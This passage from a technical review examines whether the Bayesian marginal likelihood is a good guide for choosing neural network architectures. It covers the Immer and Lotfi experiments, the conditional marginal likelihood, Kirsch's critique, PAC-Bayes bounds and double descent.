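These results are limited evidence for the marginal likelihood. The estimate starts from a variational posterior with a separate Gaussian for every weight, then applies Laplace's method around its centre. Approximations that ignore interactions between weights tend to penalise large networks too heavily, so the peak at intermediate sizes may be partly an artefact. In a further test on simulated heart signals, Islam and colleagues ranked the networks within each level by training error instead of marginal likelihood, and the procedure selected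 the same networks. In that case, the split into levels and the validation test were enough to determine the choice.

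## Does a higher marginal likelihood mean better predictions?

The glucose study used the marginal likelihood only to decide which networks to test first. A more direct check is to train many architectures, rank them by a marginal likelihood estimated from the training data alone, and see whether the ranking matches their accuracy on test data. Two groups did this in 2021 and 2022 on the same image datasets and drew opposite conclusions.

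### Forty networks per data set

Immer and colleagues trained about 40 networks on each of three image collections. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, they used plain convolutional networks and ResNets with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110. On FashionMNIST they used convolutional and fully connected networks. The online algorithm set a separate prior precision for each layer during training. Immer and colleagues then ranked the networks by marginal likelihood, which they estimated by Laplace's method with the diagonal empirical Fisher matrix as the curvature.

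Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 100% for identical rankings, around zero for unrelated ones and −100% for opposite ones. The correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 97% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on FashionMNIST. Wider ResNets had higher marginal likelihoods and higher accuracy. Neither quantity showed a clear trend with depth, so the experiment gives little evidence about how to choose a depth.

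The estimated marginal likelihood can favour a larger network. On one-dimensional regression data, it was higher for a network with three hidden layers and 5,221 weights than for one with a single hidden layer and 151 weights, and the larger network followed the wave in the data better. On FashionMNIST, though, it often favoured a much smaller network over a slightly more accurate one. Immer and colleagues suggest this is why the correlation was lower there.

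A rank correlation of 97% is limited evidence that a method can pick the best network, because the candidates ranged from tiny to large and very poor networks are easy to tell from good ones. A method that put the 30 weakest of 40 networks in perfect order and the best ten in random order would still have an average rank correlation of about 98%.

### The same test with fixed priors

Lotfi and colleagues reconstructed the CIFAR experiments with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets of varying depth and width. They used Kronecker-factored curvature and measured accuracy by averaging the predictions of 20 samples from the Laplace posterior. In one set of runs, they fixed the prior precision at 100, 0.1 or 0.001 for every network.

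At a precision of 100, networks with higher marginal likelihoods were more accurate. At lower precisions the correlation became increasingly negative, so less accurate networks tended to have higher marginal likelihoods. The precision had little effect on the accuracies.

The reversal comes from the penalty in Laplace's method, which is $\frac12\log(1+g_i/\alpha)$ for a direction with curvature $g_i$. Lowering the prior precision $\alpha$ from 100 to 0.001 increases the penalty by up to $\frac12\log 100{,}000 \approx 5.8$ nats for each direction that the data determine well. If one network has 50,000 more such directions than another, its penalty grows by up to 290,000 nats more. By comparison, going from uniform guessing to perfect prediction on the CIFAR-100 training set raises the log likelihood by only $50{,}000\log 100 \approx 230{,}000$ nats. With a weak prior, the marginal likelihood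 therefore ranks networks mostly by size, smallest first.

Tuning a separate precision for each layer, as Immer and colleagues had done, made the correlation positive again. Tuning one precision for the whole network made it positive when the ResNets were included, but it stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks alone. MacKay similarly found in the 1990s that the marginal likelihood tracked test error poorly until he gave each layer its own prior variance.

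The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. The later one refutes the general advice to pick whichever model has the higher marginal likelihood, but tuning one precision per layer worked for both groups. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory gives no reason to prefer that choice. Tuning fewer settings broke the correlation, and they argue that tuning many more, such as a mean and variance for each weight, would break it too.

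In a related experiment, they trained six image networks, from LeNet with 62,006 weights to VGG19 with 20 million, on between 250 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The estimated marginal likelihood correlated positively with test log-likelihood for small training sets and negatively for large ones. This is weak evidence about the exact marginal likelihood, because they used a diagonal approximation to the curvature, which overstates the penalty for weights that the data determine only jointly.

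### An exact example where the wrong model wins

There are two possible explanations for the failures. Laplace's method may estimate the marginal likelihood badly in large networks, in which case a better estimate might rank them correctly. Or even the exact marginal likelihood may be a poor guide to how well a trained model predicts. To test the latter, Lotfi and colleagues used a model whose marginal likelihood has an exact formula:

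$$f(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} a_d \sin(dx) + b_d\cos(dx).$$

They generated 100 noisy points from a function of order $D = 9$, with coefficients drawn from Gaussians of standard deviation $1/d^2$ and noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then compared an order-3 model with an order-9 model, both with Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1 on every coefficient.

| Model | Prior standard deviation of the coefficients | Log marginal likelihood | Fit to the true function |
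|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | 1 | 53.8 | too simple |
| Order 9 | 1 | 28.9 | close |
| Order 9, corrected | $1/d^2$ | similar to order 3 | close |

The first two log marginal likelihoods differ by 24.9 nats, which is a Bayes factor of about 65 billion in favour of the model that cannot represent the true function. These values are exact, so computing the marginal likelihood more accurately would not help.

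The prior causes this mismatch. Since $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$, a prior standard deviation of 1 on every coefficient gives the output of an order-$D$ model a variance of $D$ at any input. The output's standard deviation is therefore 3 for the order-9 model and 1.7 for the order-3 model, compared with about 1.04 for the process that generated the data. The order-9 model's first predictions are too spread out, so it loses many nats on them. After about 50 points, it predicts each new point better than the order-3 model, but its log marginal likelihood stays lower until there are 297 points. From 100 points on, it closes the gap by only about 0.13 nats per point on average. For any sample size between about 50 and 296, the marginal likelihood therefore selects the model that predicts worse.

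With the better prior, the marginal likelihood no longer penalises the larger model, so a defender of Bayesian model comparison could blame the order-9 model's loss on its original prior and recommend correcting it. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a good prior would make these problems less severe, but point out that people compare models precisely when they don't know which prior is reasonable. This seems right for networks, since nobody knows the equivalent of $1/d^2$ for the weights of a ResNet.

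A wrong assumption elsewhere in the model can have the same effect. Lotfi and colleagues generated 50 points from a Gaussian process whose kernel has a parameter $\alpha$ controlling how strongly distant outputs are correlated. When they assumed the correct noise level, the exact marginal likelihood was a reasonable guide to the best $\alpha$. When they assumed a noise standard deviation twice the true value, the marginal likelihood peaked near $\alpha = 0$, where predictions on test data were worst.

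They also argue that the marginal likelihood ignores the benefit of posterior averaging, because its log equals the average fit of single weight settings minus the KL divergence. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the log marginal likelihood is also the sum of the log-probabilities that successive posterior averages give to the next example, so it includes the benefit of averaging.

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

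The Fourier example makes the marginal likelihood look quite unlike the usual practice of testing on held-out data. But Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that it is a form of held-out testing. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation holds out $p$ examples, fits the model to the rest, scores the held-out predictions, and averages the scores over every possible choice of the $p$ examples. If the score is the log-probability under the posterior average, then

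$$\log p(D \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{N} S(p),$$

where $S(p)$ is the average score per held-out example.

Two examples are enough to show why. The chain rule gives $\log p(D) = \log p(t_1) + \log p(t_2 \mid t_1)$, and also $\log p(D) = \log p(t_2) + \log p(t_1 \mid t_2)$. Averaging the two lines gives

$$\log p(D) = \tfrac12\left[\log p(t_1) + \log p(t_2)\right] + \tfrac12\left[\log p(t_1 \mid t_2) + \log p(t_2 \mid t_1)\right].$$

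The first bracket is the leave-two-out score, which uses no training data, and the second is the leave-one-out score. With $N$ examples, we average the chain rule over every ordering in the same way.

The marginal likelihood can mislead people choosing a network because it gives every training-set size equal weight, whereas someone who will train on 50,000 images cares about performance with nearly 50,000. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms come from models trained on less than 5% of the data on average. With 50,000 images, 5,000 terms come from models that have seen about 2,500 images on average. One of those terms involves no training at all, so it tests only the prior.

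Fong and Holmes also proved that the logarithm is the only smoothly decreasing function of the loss that gives the same total score for every ordering of the examples, apart from a change of scale that the posterior must share. This justifies using the marginal likelihood to measure sequential prediction, but not to predict performance at one sample size.

To fix this, they start scoring only after training on part of the data. They suggest 10% or 50%, or ten examples per parameter if that is less than 10% of the data. The resulting score depends much less on how vague the prior is.

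### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues proposed the same correction for neural networks and called it the conditional marginal likelihood. It leaves out the first $m-1$ terms of the chain rule:

$$\log p(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^{N} \log p(D_i \mid D_{<i}).$$

In the ten-observation example, leaving out the first term removed most of the effect of the prior's width. The conditional score is also easier to estimate than the full marginal likelihood, because weights drawn from a posterior based on most of the data usually fit the rest reasonably well, unlike weights drawn from the prior.

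In the Fourier example, the order-3 model had a conditional score of 11.45 given about 85 points. Lotfi and colleagues report 28.9 for the order-9 model, but this must be a misprint. It equals the model's full marginal likelihood, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, no prediction can score above 1.38 per point, or about 22 in total. A perfect model would have an average total of 13 or 14, so the order-9 model could still score higher than the order-3 model, but by only a few nats.

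For image networks they used the following procedure.

1. Train on 80% of the training data and fit a Laplace approximation there.
2. Rescale the width of this approximate posterior to maximise accuracy on another 5%.
3. Draw 20 sets of weights and compute the probability each one gives to all the labels in the remaining 15%. Average the 20 probabilities and take the logarithm.

The conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at both strong and weak prior precisions, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Estimating it from noisy gradient descent samples gave similar results. But the procedure requires holding back some data, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of the marginal likelihood.

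The largest plain convolutional networks didn't fit the pattern. They were accurate but overconfident, and their conditional scores were too low. Lotfi and colleagues give a small example of how this happens. Suppose one sampled network gives the correct labels of two held-out points probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the networks' probabilities for each label gives 0.5, so the product for the two labels is 0.25. The conditional marginal likelihood multiplies each network's probabilities before averaging, which gives 0.09. The two calculations would agree if both networks had given 0.5 to each label. Dividing the networks' outputs by a fitted temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme, improved the correlation.

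The conditional score also worked for tuning. In deep kernel learning, a network transforms the inputs to a Gaussian process, and the user tunes the network's weights by marginal likelihood. Tuning them by the conditional score instead gave better predictions on regression problems with a few hundred examples or fewer, but the difference disappeared as the data grew. On a task of estimating head poses from images, the average squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel, but the standard errors were 0.04 and 0.08, so this gain could be noise. Tuning many settings by the conditional score can also overfit, because it fits the held-out examples too.

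### Kirsch's critique

Andreas Kirsch examined these results in a 2024 article for ICLR Blogposts and argued mainly that the choice of score should depend on how people will use the model. The last term of the chain rule, averaged over orderings, is the leave-one-out cross-validation score, which is relevant for a network that will not keep learning after training. The sum of many terms matters for a model that keeps learning as data arrive, such as a language model adapting to examples in its prompt.

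With unlimited data, all of these scores rank the models the same way, because the early terms become a negligible share of the average. With limited data, the learning curves can cross. A model with a well-chosen prior but limited flexibility may predict best at first, and a more flexible model with a worse prior may overtake it later. The order-3 and order-9 models behave this way. Kirsch notes that neural networks may need an impractically large amount of data for the scores to agree.

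Kirsch also found a bug in the first version of the 2022 paper. The code for the image networks averaged the 20 predictions for each image separately before taking logarithms, which gives the validation loss of the posterior average instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the code and found qualitatively similar results. They replied that the bug affected one panel of one figure, that most of their experiments used exact formulas, and that they had never proposed the conditional score as a replacement for cross-validation.

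More damagingly, the posterior-averaged validation loss, which the code had computed by accident, tracked test accuracy better than the conditional marginal likelihood did. Lotfi and colleagues describe the two correlations as similar. For the plain convolutional networks, the corrected conditional scores were almost the same as the ordinary validation loss of the single trained network. Kirsch found this by overlaying the published plots, not by rerunning the experiment.

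The formula suggests a reason for the match. The held-out 15% contains 7,500 images, so if one of the 20 sampled networks does better than the rest by only 0.01 nats per image, its probability for the whole set is $e^{75}$ times larger. The average of the 20 is then practically that network's value divided by 20, and the estimate is close to the validation loss of the best single sample. Drawing 100 samples instead of 20 made no visible difference, which fits this explanation.

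Over the full set of networks, those with a better ordinary validation loss tended to have lower test accuracy at weak prior precisions, probably because the loss heavily penalizes the few mistakes that overconfident networks make. People who care about accuracy can avoid this by ranking networks by validation accuracy. Neither ranking experiment tested whether choosing by marginal likelihood gives a better network than choosing by validation accuracy.

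Finally, Kirsch built a linear regression where every score can fail, with 64 input features, 500 training examples, and true coefficients drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2. He compared three models with different prior widths and noise levels, all of them wrong. The marginal likelihood didn't identify the best model, and the version conditioned on half of the data did so only after about 400 examples. The set-up is artificial, because the outputs had no noise and 64 examples are enough to determine the coefficients exactly, but it shows that conditioning on part of the data reduces the influence of a bad prior without removing it.

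### What a generalisation bound adds

Another argument for the marginal likelihood comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Its theorems limit the average loss on new data of a network drawn at random from some distribution over the weights. Lotfi and colleagues discuss a version that Germain and colleagues proved in 2016. Suppose the loss on any example, $-\log p(t \mid x, w)$, always lies between $a$ and $b$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, a draw from the exact posterior has an average loss on new data of at most

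$$a + \frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\left[1 - e^{a}\left(p(D \mid M)\,\delta\right)^{1/N}\right].$$

The limit depends on the fit only through the marginal likelihood, and a higher marginal likelihood lowers it. Choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood therefore also chooses the one with the lowest guaranteed limit.

But a better guarantee doesn't imply better predictions, because the limit can be far above the true loss. For example, the ResNet from the 2021 study has an estimated log marginal likelihood of −0.717 per CIFAR-10 image. If we treat that estimate as exact and set $a = 0$, $b = 4$ (so that no label gets a probability below 1.8%) and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula guarantees an average loss below 2.09. Uniform guessing has a loss of 2.30, and the trained network's test loss was about 0.60. When limits are this loose, their order is weak evidence of the order of the true losses.

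The guarantee also assumes that somebody fixed the model before seeing the data. To cover $k$ models, one replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/k$, which adds a penalty of $\log k$ nats. For 40 architectures this is 3.7 nats. Lotfi and colleagues warn that tuning continuous settings loses the guarantee because it searches infinitely many models. Choosing the settings from a finite grid would preserve it, often with a small penalty. Six values for each of 400 layer settings would add 717 nats, or 0.014 per image. Six values for each of a million weights would add 1.8 million nats, or 36 per image, which would make the guarantee useless.

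PAC-Bayes theory is also a poor guide to network design. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers usually get the tightest bounds by compressing networks so much that accuracy suffers, while adding weights usually improves accuracy but loosens the bounds. Conditioning the theorem on part of the data gives bounds based on the conditional marginal likelihood, which are often tighter.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that many measures of generalisation are fragile, takes a more favourable view of a bound that works with functions instead of weights. Its complexity term is the marginal likelihood of the infinitely wide version of the network. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) found that this bound rose when they corrupted the training labels, ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, and tracked how fast error falls with more data. These are mostly differences between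 data sets, not architectures. The bound depends only on the data and the architecture's prior over functions, so it gives the same value for two training runs of one network, even if one run used a bad learning rate and predicts much worse.

### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls a second time once models grow past the size that fits the training data exactly. *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) argues that this is consistent with Occam's razor. The marginal likelihood penalises complexity, but a large model's error depends on its prior over the weights, and with a suitable prior it can predict well.

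They fit polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from $\sin(5x)$. Where many polynomials pass through all the points, they use the one with the smallest coefficients. Test error was lowest around degree 5, peaked near degree 20, where the number of coefficients roughly matches the number of points, and fell again above degree 30. These results don't support their conclusion that one can skip the search for the best degree and get a good model "for free" by using a very large one. They report that degree 50 predicted better than the worst case near degree 20, but not that it matched degree 5.

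The general argument is sound, and the Fourier example illustrates it. Its two order-9 models have the same number of coefficients, but only the one with the poor prior did worse than the order-3 model. Polson and Sokolov go too far when they write that the marginal likelihood always favours models with fewer dimensions. With a prior width of 1, the ten observations favoured the model with the extra parameter by 5.5 to 1.

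Hu and Hodgkinson tested in 2026 whether their interpolating information criterion, which approximates the marginal likelihood for models that fit their training data exactly, ranks such models in the same order as test error. They fitted linear models on random Fourier features to eight data sets, varied the number of features, and repeated the test with three penalties, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, squares or cubes. With the squared penalty, the rank correlation between the criterion and test error was 1.00 on six data sets, 0.98 on handwritten digits and 0.80 on facial temperature measurements. The other two penalties gave similar figures.

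Correlations this high are less impressive than they look. On the temperature data, the criterion fell steadily as the number of features grew. If test error also falls steadily, always picking the largest model works just as well. Polynomial features on the same data gave a more informative check, because larger models did not keep improving. There, the criterion followed the test error instead of continuing to fall.

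With the cubic penalty, the criterion also gives no answer when there are more than three features per training example, because concentrating the whole prior on the fitted weights then maximises the marginal likelihood. Hu and Hodgkinson count this as a failure of the marginal likelihood approach and compare it to the cold posterior effect.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the marginal likelihood for tuning, where the evidence for it is strongest. The paper on the JAX package *laplax* (2025) describes maximising it as a common way to choose a model's settings. Researchers who compare whole models are more cautious. Gloeckler et al. (2026), who work with scientific simulators, object that the prior determines what counts as complexity in the marginal likelihood, and that this definition may not suit the task. Their method therefore lets the user set how strongly to prefer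 simple models. The user can change this setting after seeing the data, without retraining, and compare the resulting models.
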